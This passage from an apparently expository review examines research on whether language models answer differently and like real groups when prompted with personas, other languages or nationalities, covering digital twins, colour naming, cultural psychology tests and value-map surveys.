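This resembles the caricaturing model that sorted the odd chair, though in a milder form. Gemini's total variance was not far below the human total, but descriptions accounted for more than three times as much variance in its answers as in people's. The remainder, which descriptions did not explain, was low partly because the researchers set Gemini's temperature to zero, so identical descriptions would have produced nearly identical answers. But GPT-5-mini ran with its normal randomness and had an even smaller remainder. When the researchers asked it the same questions three times, the variance across its repeated answers was only 12% of the human remainder. People's answers contain some random error, but the gap persisted when the researchers assumed that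 this error made up half of the human variance.

The exaggeration was greatest for questions about authority and trust. When the question was whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, descriptions accounted for more than five times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's. This was more than the total variance in people's answers. On interest in politics, descriptions affected the models' answers too little, because the models chose "quite interested" in 80% and 89% of cases, compared with 33% for people.

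### Switching to a scheme few people hold

The survey also gives some evidence about how the models relate ideas to one another, which is part of a conceptual scheme. One question asked whether the government should reduce differences in income. How much a person valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but 14% in real people's answers, where country mattered more. The models seem to link valuing equality with favouring redistribution much more closely than real people do.

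For each question, Suchecki and Florès fitted one formula to all 14,000 people, adding up the effect of each attribute. On average, these formulas predicted 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. If the models had used very different rules for different kinds of people, a single formula should have fitted less well. The models may therefore have one set of connections between ideas and apply it to whatever values the prompt supplies, so that their answers change but much of the scheme behind them stays the same.

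A model can also give a group's typical answer to every question and still portray an unusual member. Suppose 70% of a group give the typical answer to each of ten questions, and their answers to different questions are independent. Only about 3% of the group (0.7<sup>10</sup>) would give all ten typical answers. Real answers are correlated, so the true share would usually be higher, but a model that always gives the typical answer leaves out most of the ways members combine their views.

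Suchecki and Florès found signs of this narrowness. They estimated how many independent patterns the answers to the 15 questions contained, using a measure that would be 15 if the answers were all unrelated and 1 if a single scale explained them all. The result was nearly 10 for people and about 5 for both models. They also cite work by Kumagae and Kaneko, who measured how far each real survey respondent was from the most similar simulated one. Simulated respondents from six models generally matched the real ones less closely than respondents made by drawing each answer at random from the human answers to that question, a method that ignores every connection between a person's views.

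A stereotyping model therefore does switch, because its typical answer changes when the prompt names another group, often too much. But many members of each group would not recognize the view it portrays as their own.

### Digital twins

Demographic labels are crude cues, so some researchers have given models much more information. A digital twin is a model that receives detailed data about one real person and answers new questions as that person would. In 2024, Park and colleagues built digital twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. Ahn and colleagues report that the twins reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

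A model can score this high while knowing very little about the individual. Suppose 80% of people give the most common answer to each question, and people repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A model that ignores the interview and always gives the most common answer will be right 80% of the time, which is 89% as accurate as the participants are at repeating themselves (80/90). Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used simulated answers. Only six compared the simulated answers with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how accurate the average human answer would have been.

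Park and colleagues' data are not public, so other researchers have used Twin-2K-500, which contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), digital twins built from this dataset were about 72% accurate, or 88% of people's consistency with their own answers. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and gave their twins the same tasks. The table compares several ways of predicting people's answers. Accuracy is one minus the average error as a share of the response scale, and correlation measures how well a method captures differences between people.

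| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The additional answers helped the model tell people apart somewhat better, but hardly improved its accuracy. The twins' answers still varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by 0.132 on average from those of models given only the demographic facts, and by 0.252 from those of the people they represented. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence of stereotyping. Some of the gap is expected, because two versions of one model share many tendencies, while people are not perfectly consistent.

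Newer models did not help. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, but GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero gave the best correlation, 0.232. All these models are from 2025, so models released in 2026 may do better.

Ahn and colleagues used the same data to study what the twins were missing. They subtracted the average human answer to each question, leaving each person's deviation from it. Because participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice, the researchers could estimate that 61% of the variance in these deviations was stable and the rest was noise. Most of the stable variance was specific to the question. For instance, a person may like jazz and dislike cilantro without generally giving higher or lower answers than others.

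The twins recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Predicting the average human answer was more accurate than using the twins. But the twins used some personal information, because their small success almost vanished when the researchers assigned their answers to other participants. The study resembles the experiment suggested earlier for finches, in which a model would see some of a person's answers and predict the rest, except that the study's questions are mostly about attitudes and preferences.

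Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of data, can restore much of the spread in answers. In the 19 new studies, training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the typical spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human level. But the model became worse at predicting which person would give which answer, and the question-specific part it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in deviations. The wider spread is still an improvement for simulating a group, where it matters less which simulated member gives which answer. However, the fine-tuned model did not match the average human answers any better.

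### When averages are enough

Argyle and colleagues proposed using silicon samples to try out questions and hypotheses before paying for a human survey, and many such uses require only each group's typical answer. They never claimed that GPT-3 could simulate a specific individual.

Suchecki and Florès's results support this to some extent. They estimated the typical answer of people with a given description. The models' answers correlated with it at 0.59 and 0.55, while the answers of real people with that description correlated at only 0.44, because individuals vary so much. One simulated answer may therefore be more informative than one real answer for finding out which groups are more religious or more worried about the climate. They recommend simulated respondents for exploring ideas, testing questionnaires and comparing broad groups, but not for studying differences within a group. A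 caricature can correctly show which of two groups favours something more, even if it exaggerates the difference.

The models' averages are often wrong, though. In the European survey, the models' average answer to a question typically differed from people's average by about half a standard deviation of the human answers. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the typical error was 0.35 standard deviations. A researcher would expect a similar error from surveying roughly eight randomly chosen people, because the average of *n* such people has an error of about 1/√*n* standard deviations. Simulating thousands more twins would not reduce the models' error, because the twins all share the model's bias.

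## What changes when the question is put in another language

A persona prompt names a group, so it often resembles text about that group. A question can be asked in Russian without naming a group, and Russian speakers presumably wrote most of the Russian text that a model learned from. If the model learned their categories from that text, asking in Russian should be one of the better ways to elicit them.

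### Colour names

Colours allow an unusually direct test, because researchers can show speakers of two languages the same samples and see where each group places the boundaries between colours. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter blues (*goluboj*) and darker ones (*sinij*), while English speakers call both blue.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave three OpenAI models the hex codes (such as #FF0000 for red) of 330 colours from an earlier international survey and asked them to choose one of 15 names for each. The researchers showed the colours themselves to 103 native English speakers and 51 native Russian speakers, who chose from the same lists.

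The adjusted Rand index measures how closely the model's answers match people's, based on whether each pair of colours gets the same name or different names. A score of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, while the older GPT-3 scored 0.39 and 0.35. English speakers in two earlier laboratory experiments matched the new English-speaking participants at only 0.73 and 0.75, so a model shouldn't be expected to score 1.

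In Russian, GPT-4 used both words for blue but divided the colours between them differently than people did. *Sinij*, the darker blue, was its most common answer for 18 colours and *goluboj* for 33, while the human figures were 29 and 26. GPT-4 called about as many colours blue as people did (51 against 55), but it used *sinij* for only about a third of them, while people used it for about half. The model also had trouble in English, where "turquoise" was its most common answer for 46 colours, against 15 for people. Reading hex codes is an odd way to judge colours, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with concepts. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and its successors may do better.

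The split between the Russian blues is evidence of switching, but it does not show that GPT-4 had learned a Russian way of sorting colours. The list of names already contained both words, so the model only had to divide the blues between them. It could have treated *goluboj* as "light blue" and sorted by lightness, much as a subordinate bilingual would. Because the adjusted Rand index ignores the names, researchers could test this by comparing GPT-4's Russian groupings with those of both Russian and English speakers. If the groupings fitted both equally well, the model would have switched vocabulary without matching Russian speakers' categories any better than English speakers'.

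Marjieh and colleagues also asked the models how similar pairs of colours were, and GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. But they varied the language only in the naming task, so GPT-4 may rate the similarity of colours the same way in both languages and only name them differently, as Chinese and English speakers seem to do with containers.

An older and much smaller model learned the basic colour terms of both English and Mandarin and largely kept the two systems separate. In *Generating Bilingual Pragmatic Color References*, Monroe, Hu and colleagues (2018) had pairs of people play a game in which one player describes one of three colours and the other tries to pick it out. They trained a neural network on the players' English and Mandarin descriptions, with an extra input of 0 or 1 indicating which language to use. In the trained network, the two languages had only minor influence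 on each other's colour terms.

The two languages did affect each other in other ways. The researchers had about ten times as much English data as Chinese. When they used the network to work out which colour a player had described, adding the English data raised its accuracy on Chinese from 67.8% to 72.9%, while adding the Chinese data lowered its accuracy on English from 83.1% to 81.4%. But adding only about as much English as they had Chinese made the Chinese results much worse. The network had an easier task than a chatbot does, because it learned from people who were looking at the colours, and the extra input always identified the language.

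In larger models, an apparent difference between languages can come from gaps in what the model knows. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) asked six small models that accept images to name 957 colours in their own words, in ten languages. The models shared 22 colour terms in Chinese, 21 in English, 13 in Spanish and only six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. French speakers use far more than seven colour names, and Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the shortfall to uneven training data. The counts also include only terms that every model used, so one weak model can lower them. These short lists are therefore not evidence of a French or Italian conceptual scheme.

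### Chinese and English answers to psychological tests

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) reported in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* that GPT was more interdependent and more holistic when prompted in Chinese than in English. Interdependent people give more weight to their relationships and groups, and holistic thinkers pay more attention to context than to separate objects and formal rules. Psychologists have found both tendencies more common in China than in the United States.

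Dolan (2026) interviews two of the researchers and describes the tests in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. The researchers gave each test to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and collected 100 answers in each language. In one task, the models chose between pairs of circles to represent how close a person is to relatives or colleagues, and the pairs they chose in Chinese overlapped more. In Chinese, they were also more likely to explain behaviour by the situation, to expect things to change, and to reject a logically valid argument with an absurd conclusion.

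The language affected practical advice too. GPT was more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about protecting the family when asked in Chinese, and one about the customer's own peace of mind when asked in English. Lu and colleagues also ran what they call exploratory tests, in which they added a sentence to the English prompts telling the model that it was an average person born and living in China. Its answers moved toward those it gave in Chinese.

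Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards are hard to apply here, because a model's repeated answers often vary so little that even a small gap between two averages counts as a large effect. The 100 repetitions also add little information if the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Sun and Wang (2025) say in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* that the original study set the temperature to zero, which would make nearly identical answers likely.

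Sun and Wang also objected that Lu and colleagues had used only 4 to 12 items per task, tested only two models, and not released their prompts. Sun and Wang therefore wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5. On average, the language of the prompt made almost no difference. In one experiment, the models estimated how likely a social situation was to improve, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their estimates differed by 0.005 between languages but rose by 0.165 when the prompt mentioned that people can grow and change.

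Some individual models' ratings changed with the language. On questions about the causes of behaviour, Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale, while ERNIE's and GPT-4.1's were about 0.18 points lower. Averaging over models partly cancels these opposite shifts.

Sun and Wang also changed the original tests in ways that could have hidden an effect. They replaced the scales that measure collectivism with the questions about whether situations would improve, which seem to measure something else. Their description of the experiment on the causes of behaviour includes an instruction to respond as an average Chinese person. A similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones in Lu and colleagues' results, so Sun and Wang's would have removed much of the difference they were looking for. A sample prompt also included an instruction not to make assumptions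 about anyone's cultural background. The experiments are good evidence that the language effect is easy to suppress, but weaker evidence that the original results were wrong.

### The same words sorted differently

Lu and colleagues mostly measured attitudes and reasoning. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) included a task that is closer to a test of conceptual schemes. They gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 groups of three words, such as seagull, sky and dog, and asked which two belong together. Pairing the seagull with the dog groups them by category, as animals, while pairing it with the sky uses a relationship between them. Earlier research found that East Asians choose relational pairs more often than Americans do. The table shows the models' average scores over 100 runs in each language, with higher scores meaning more relational pairs.

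| Model | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| Average of both | 7.10 | 7.04 |

GPT-4o chose considerably more relational pairs in Chinese, as the human research would predict, while ERNIE chose considerably fewer. Hu and colleagues nonetheless take the nearly equal averages as a sign that the relationships between these concepts stay stable whatever the language. They also report ERNIE's reversal and count it as evidence that language does not make models switch as bilingual people do.

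On another task, the two models rated possible reasons for an employee's lateness. As predicted, ERNIE gave more weight to the individual in English than in Chinese (4.84 against 4.66 on a seven-point scale), but GPT-4o barely changed. Each model therefore behaved as predicted on only one of the two tasks.

These results suggest that the language of a prompt changes many separate tendencies in a model's answers, and that some of these changes happen to match cultural differences among people. If Chinese prompts selected a Chinese conceptual scheme, the answers should shift in the predicted direction on most tasks. People are not always consistent either, as the mainland Chinese students' mixed responses to American images showed.

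### Emotions

Research on emotions has also found that Americans tend to say they would ideally feel excited more often than Chinese people do, while Chinese people put more value on feeling calm. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Havaldar and colleagues as part of their evidence that models perform poorly in non-Western contexts. They tested whether the language of the prompt changed the feelings that GPT-4o and ERNIE gave as ideal.

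Across both models, the average rating for excited states was 4.52 in English and 4.12 in Chinese, and for calm states it was 4.93 in English and 4.72 in Chinese. Because English raised both, Hu and colleagues conclude that it made the models more emotional in general rather than more American. But calm states led excited ones by 0.60 points in Chinese and 0.41 in English, so the relative preference for calm was weaker in English, as expected.

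This comparison is unreliable because the scale stopped at 5. ERNIE gave calm states the maximum score in every English run, so the scale could not have shown a stronger preference for them. Word counts have no such limit. When the models described an ideal state in their own words, they used an average of 1.90 calm words and 0.44 excited words in Chinese, compared with 2.83 and 1.50 in English. Calm words made up 81% of these words in Chinese and 65% in English, again in the expected direction.

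Image generators gave the opposite result from text models. When Hu and colleagues asked them to draw a person succeeding at something, Chinese prompts produced more excited scenes than English ones (105 against 87) and fewer calm ones (12 against 31). The image generators were separate from the text models, so this doesn't contradict the text results, but it is another reason to doubt that a Chinese prompt reliably brings out Chinese ideas about emotion.

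### Writing in a language or speaking as its speaker

Lu and colleagues' exploratory tests suggest that a persona might replace a change of language, which would be convenient for researchers who can't read the language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compared the two methods on 600 requests for advice about work, friends, partners and family from a public English-language forum. It used eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve languages besides English.

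In one method, the models read and answered the question in translation, for example in Korean, while in the other they read the English question and answered in English as a native Korean speaker. In a separate task, the models chose between three kinds of action: confrontation (raising the problem directly), disengagement (avoiding the other person) and redirection (options such as compromise or mediation).

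| Recommended action | Ordinary English prompt | Question in the other language | English prompt with native-speaker persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Redirection | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Disengagement | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

Changing the language reduced confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, while using a persona reduced it by only 1.8. The persona advice also contained more words about support and belonging than the advice in other languages, but an automated evaluator rated it as less concrete and less attentive to other people's feelings. Languages with more confrontation under one method often had more under the other, so personas reproduced some of the differences between languages.

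We would expect a gap like this if an English persona prompt draws on what outsiders write about Korean speakers and a Korean prompt draws on what Korean speakers write themselves. But Won and Hu did not collect advice from real speakers, so the persona's answers may be closer to what those speakers would advise. Their averages also cover languages as different as Dutch, Persian and Korean, so something common to all translated questions, such as softer wording, could reduce confrontation even if none of these languages elicits its own culture's advice.

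Differences in wording may also partly explain why Lu and colleagues' persona seemed to work better as a substitute. Their prompt specified a person born and living in China, whereas a "native Korean speaker" could live anywhere and have grown up in any culture.

In another experiment, the language and a cultural cue had opposite effects. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that ChatGPT-4o rated a person's depression at 68.2 when the key message was in English and 66.7 when it was in Chinese. But it gave higher ratings when the people in the story were Chinese speakers living in China (68.6) than when they were English speakers living in the United States (66.3). A Chinese message may make the model judge more as a Chinese writer would, while a story set in China may change only whom it is judging. The language had a much larger effect on whether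 the model would recommend a therapist (81.2 in English, 72.3 in Chinese) than on its depression ratings, and the setting had no significant effect on the recommendation.

### Four explanations of a language effect

Suppose a model calls an odd piece of furniture a chair more often in Dutch than in English. Dutch speakers may count such objects as chairs more readily than English speakers do, and the model may have learned this from them. Of the four explanations considered here, this difference in categories would most directly support the hypothesis that models hold switchable schemes.

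The model's Dutch and English training text could also come from different sources. If much of the Dutch text came from furniture shops and much of the English from novels, the model might have learned how shops and novelists use words, rather than how Dutch and English speakers do. The two are hard to separate because a model learns its categories from text. The source of the text matters most when a language has several communities of speakers. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang points out that people in Singapore and Malaysia use English widely, while most English training data comes from individualistic cultures such as the United States. A Singaporean who asks a question in English may therefore get an American answer. Researchers could test this by keeping the language fixed and varying where the writer seems to live. If the answers changed about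 as much as they do between languages, the language effect might mostly reflect who wrote the training text.

Translation is a third possible cause, since the Dutch question may not mean quite the same as the English one. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* reports that models rated people as more emotionally perceptive than AI in English but not in Chinese. Translating the terms back into English showed that the Chinese phrase meant being considerate, not being sensitive to emotions. The models also favoured people on intrinsic worth, but less strongly in Chinese. Mistranslation is a less likely explanation there because that term had passed the same check, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

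Won and Hu checked for translation problems by repeating their analysis with only the questions that had translated best. The differences in confrontation and redirection between the two methods kept the same direction in all twelve languages, so poor translation probably doesn't explain their main result. With colour names, researchers want to measure differences in word meaning, so those differences aren't a flaw in the same way. For example, the Russian words for blue have no exact English equivalents because the two languages divide the colours differently.

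The remaining explanation is weaker competence. A model that knows little Dutch may fall back on the most common word for furniture, as the small vision-language models may have done with French colours. Competence could also explain part of Lu and colleagues' results. One of their test arguments was that all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and so cigarettes are healthy. They interpreted rejecting such arguments as a sign of intuitive, holistic thinking, but a model that is worse at logic in Chinese would reject them too. The newer models that Sun and Wang tested showed no language difference on their versions of this task. Competence is a less convincing explanation for ERNIE, though, since a Chinese company built it and presumably trained it on a lot of Chinese text.

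The circles task avoids some of these problems because the answer is a picture and does not depend on logical skill. Sun and Wang repeated it with four pictures. ERNIE answered differently in Chinese and English, as it had for Lu and colleagues, but none of the other seven models did. The language of the question therefore seems to change how closely ERNIE connects a person with others, and this effect has appeared in two versions of the model. The effect may come from the kind of Chinese text ERNIE was trained on, and neither experiment shows whether the size of the change matches the difference between Chinese and American people.

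## What changes when the prompt assigns a nationality or viewpoint

A question written in Chinese is only a weak clue to who is asking, since Chinese speakers live in many countries and hold many views. Researchers can be more explicit by stating a nationality in the prompt, or even listing the values the model should answer with. They can check the effect using surveys that people in dozens of countries have already answered.

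### Stating the values outright

Kovač and colleagues found that paragraphs about music genres changed the values a model expressed. They call a language model a "superposition of perspectives", borrowing from quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in several states at once until someone measures it. They argue that every prompt brings out some perspective, whether or not the user intends it, so a model's answers in one context reveal little about the values it would express in another. Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play is similar, but a perspective need not belong to a character, since computer code written by thousands of programmers also has one.

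The researchers used three psychological questionnaires covering ten personal values (such as security), six cultural values (such as individualism) and five personality traits. They asked each question separately, without including the model's earlier answers in the prompt, and repeated every questionnaire 50 times with the answer options in different orders.

In one experiment, ChatGPT first had a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke. The topic had a statistically significant effect on its scores for all ten personal values and all six cultural ones. For example, it scored higher on indulgence after the conversation about a joke than after the one about grammar. According to Kovač and colleagues, such changes are often much bigger than those people go through in eight years of early adulthood. However, even a small shift could have been statistically significant,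 because the software always took the most probable answer and only the order of the options varied.

The same study measured how well 16 models could adopt values on request. One prompt, for instance, told the model that it was a person who attached extreme importance to individualism. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the measure is

controllability = average score on the requested values − average score on the other values,

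averaged over a series of such requests. A model that ignored the requests would score about 0. The table shows some models' best results among several ways of making the request.

| Model | Personal values | Cultural values | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Upstage's instruction-trained Llama | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Llama base model (65 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

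The post-trained models responded to the cue in the prompt, but the base model barely did. Post-training may therefore make it easier to switch a model between perspectives, even though it narrows the answers under each cue. But base models often handle instructions and questionnaires badly, so this one could have scored low even if it had those perspectives.

Controllability also doesn't measure accuracy. A model would get the highest possible score, 1, by giving the maximum on every requested value and the minimum on all the others, which few real people would do. The prompt also spells out the values, so the model only has to turn them into answers, whereas it must supply the values itself when a prompt names a country.

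### A map of national values

Several studies of nationality prompts use the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their residents' average answers to ten survey questions on topics such as happiness, trust, authority, God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride. A statistical procedure combines the answers into two scores. One runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular ones.

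Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, report that the map's two scores capture 39% of the variation in individuals' answers, so two people at the same point may disagree on many of the questions. They also created a persona for each of 93,312 combinations of attitudes and had a model answer the ten questions as each persona. The personas covered a much larger area of the map than countries do, as real individuals probably would. But each persona's description already stated how happy, trusting and patriotic it was, so the model could often answer by repeating the description.

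In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told each of five OpenAI models only that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country, then asked the ten questions in English. They did this for 107 countries and territories, averaging the results over ten slightly different descriptions of the respondent, such as "typical person". With no country in the prompt, all five models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The table shows how far GPT-4o's answers were from the real ones, in map units.

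| Country or territory | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country in the prompt brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of the countries and territories, and GPT-4-turbo closer to 81% of them. GPT-3 moved closer to 80% of them, but its average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11.

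An average improvement does not prove that a model can distinguish between countries. GPT-4o's default position is far toward the self-expression side of the map, so any instruction that moved it toward the middle would bring it closer to most countries but further from Finland and Switzerland, which is roughly what happened here. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on open-weight models and found similar results. It also used software to search for better instructions. These often reduced the distance by moving the model away from its Western default, but still failed for some countries.

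Assigning a nationality did not move GPT-4o's answers in the same way for every country. With no country named, its answers were 4.10 units from Jordan and 0.20 from Finland. When it answered as a Jordanian, the distance to Jordan fell to 0.36, so its answers must have moved at least 3.74 units. When it answered as a Finn, the distance to Finland rose to 2.43, so its answers cannot have moved more than 2.63 units. The Jordanian and Finnish answers were therefore at least 1.1 units apart. The Finnish answers were much less accurate than the ones it gave with no country named, but these distances don't show whether GPT-4o exaggerated what is distinctive about Finns or drifted toward the middle.

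### American answers to a Chinese prompt

Newer models do not necessarily follow nationality prompts better. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which gives a country six scores, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They asked the questions in English and Chinese, and told the models to answer as Americans, as Chinese people, or as nobody in particular. They ran the survey 20 times under each condition and added up the gaps between a model's six scores and those of each country.

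When prompted in English with no nationality assigned, GPT-5, GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models scored close to the United States, with total gaps of 69 to 87 points. The DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under all six conditions. GPT-5 moved toward China when told to answer as a Chinese person, but it didn't come within 120 points, the researchers' cut-off for even "soft" alignment. GPT-4.1 came within 89 points of China when prompted in Chinese, and GPT-4o came within 115 when told in English to answer as a Chinese person.

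The table shows the total distance from China across all six models. Dividing it by 36 (six models with six scores each) gives the average gap per score.

| Prompt | Total distance from China | Average gap per score |
|---|---|---|
| English, no nationality | 1,350 | 37 |
| Chinese, no nationality | 1,145 | 32 |
| Chinese, Chinese nationality | 1,059 | 29 |
| English, Chinese nationality | 948 | 26 |

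Naming the nationality in an English prompt reduced the distance by 30%, about twice as much as switching the language did. But in Won and Hu's study of personal advice, the language mattered more than the persona, so neither cue is a general substitute for the other.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), a companion study, tested eight models on six countries with 50 surveys per condition. Seven models moved closer to the named countries overall. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had stayed near the United States in the two-country study, was now one of the most adaptable, and its total distance fell from 1,037 to 792. GPT-5's scores varied widely with the country, with an average gap of 73 points between its highest and lowest scores on a dimension. Its scores were still far from those of most of the non-Western countries, so it seems to switch a great deal but inaccurately.

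The two studies may disagree partly because they calculated the scores differently. Hofstede's formulas add a constant to each dimension, and Luther and Brown chose the constants to centre the models' scores on the scale. A constant raises or lowers a model's score equally under every cue, so it cannot create or hide a shift, but it can change which country the model appears closest to. The shifts are therefore more trustworthy than the labels "close to the United States" or "close to China".

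When the prompt named France, the models' total distance from France rose from 1,310 to 1,489, while their distance from the United States fell from 1,028 to 909. All eight models were then closer to Americans than to the French. The prompt may have evoked a general idea of a Westerner, learned mostly from American text. Much of the change in each score came from one or two questions, so even an accurate shift would be weak evidence that a model had adopted a whole national outlook.

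### Emotions under a national persona

Value surveys record what people approve of or consider important. Conceptual schemes also include how people relate situations to feelings, which *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tested in 72 people in the United States and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The study used 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions. The researchers asked people and models to imagine being in a situation and feeling a named emotion, such as guilt, then rate the situation on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it took. Psychologists call these judgements appraisals.

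Each situation is a point in a 17-dimensional space, and the situations for one emotion form a cloud. The models' clouds were tighter and further apart than the human ones. A simple classifier that guessed the emotion from the ratings scored between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models' data and 0.26 on the human data, where 1 is perfect. People's appraisals of guilty situations varied a lot and overlapped with their appraisals of other emotions, whereas each model's were more uniform.

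Assigning a nationality in the prompt barely changed the spread within the clouds or the distance between them in any model. Personality descriptions did loosen the clouds, so the measure can detect some persona effects. But the descriptions that loosened them most also made the ratings less like people's in other respects. Post-training probably did not cause the tight clouds, because they were already tight in the base version of Olmo 3. The separation between emotions grew most during an intermediate stage of training on text rich in reasoning.

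This is evidence that naming a nationality leaves the models' sharply divided emotion categories in place, but it is weaker evidence that nothing switched. If a model answering as a Japanese person rated every situation as two points more effortful, all the clouds would move together, and their sizes and the distances between them would stay the same. The study reports that personas can change the ratings without making their structure more human. Since all the participants lived in the United States, we also don't know whether Japanese people's clouds would be tighter or further apart than Americans'. If they wouldn't be, a model that accurately imitated Japanese people shouldn't change the size or spacing of its clouds either.

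### Whether the shifts are real

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for three properties that this kind of research assumes. Stability means that a model's apparent culture does not depend on trivial details of the test. Extrapolability means that if a model resembles a country on a few issues, it will resemble it on others. Steerability means that prompts can reliably make a model answer as people of a given culture do.

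The stability test used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Khan and colleagues reversed the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o had to say whose lives it valued more, it appeared to rank nationalities, as an earlier study had found, but when the researchers added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

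Extrapolability, the assumption that a culture's scores on a few dimensions predict the rest, failed for real countries as well as for models. Models answered Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries, which were then grouped by their scores. Groupings based on only one or two of the six scores matched the grouping based on all six little better than chance, and real national scores gave the same result. A model or a real country that resembles China on individualism may therefore differ from it on every other dimension, so tests on one or two dimensions can't show that a model has adopted a national outlook.

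To test steerability, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer the opinion questions as people from each of the 15 countries. With an instruction adapted from earlier research, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An instruction that software optimized on half of the questions lowered the ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country represent a nation's views better than a model told to imitate it.

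The comparison seems unfair to the models, though, because the human figures are presumably national averages, while a model gives a single answer to each question. On a four-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1, a model can only answer 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If one country averages 0.50 and another 0.60, the model's best possible answer for the first country is 0.17 from its average, while the two countries are only 0.10 apart. This could account for much of a ratio of 1.94, but not for 6.14, which is suspiciously high. With a standard deviation of 0.114, two countries typically differ by about 0.16, and six times that is almost the length of the scale. Random answers would usually be closer, so a problem with the format or the scoring may have inflated this ratio.

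Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, returned to the Inglehart–Welzel map with 12 models. They asked the ten questions in neutral, friendly and combative tones, with ten descriptions of the respondent for each tone, and repeated one version with different random seeds (numbers that determine the sampling). For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between seeds + variation between wordings) / variation between models,

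where each variation is a standard deviation. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that they could score, or 42%. In those cases, a single survey cannot reliably distinguish the model from the others.

Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding the two kinds of noise is a cautious choice. If each is 0.6 times the variation between models, adding them gives a ratio of 1.2. Independent sources of noise combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give 0.85. The ratio also rises when models agree more, because the variation between them is the denominator.

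Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model by up to 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, while one small Qwen model moved by at most 0.11. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. The standard deviation of those answers was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so many of the changes were probably small.

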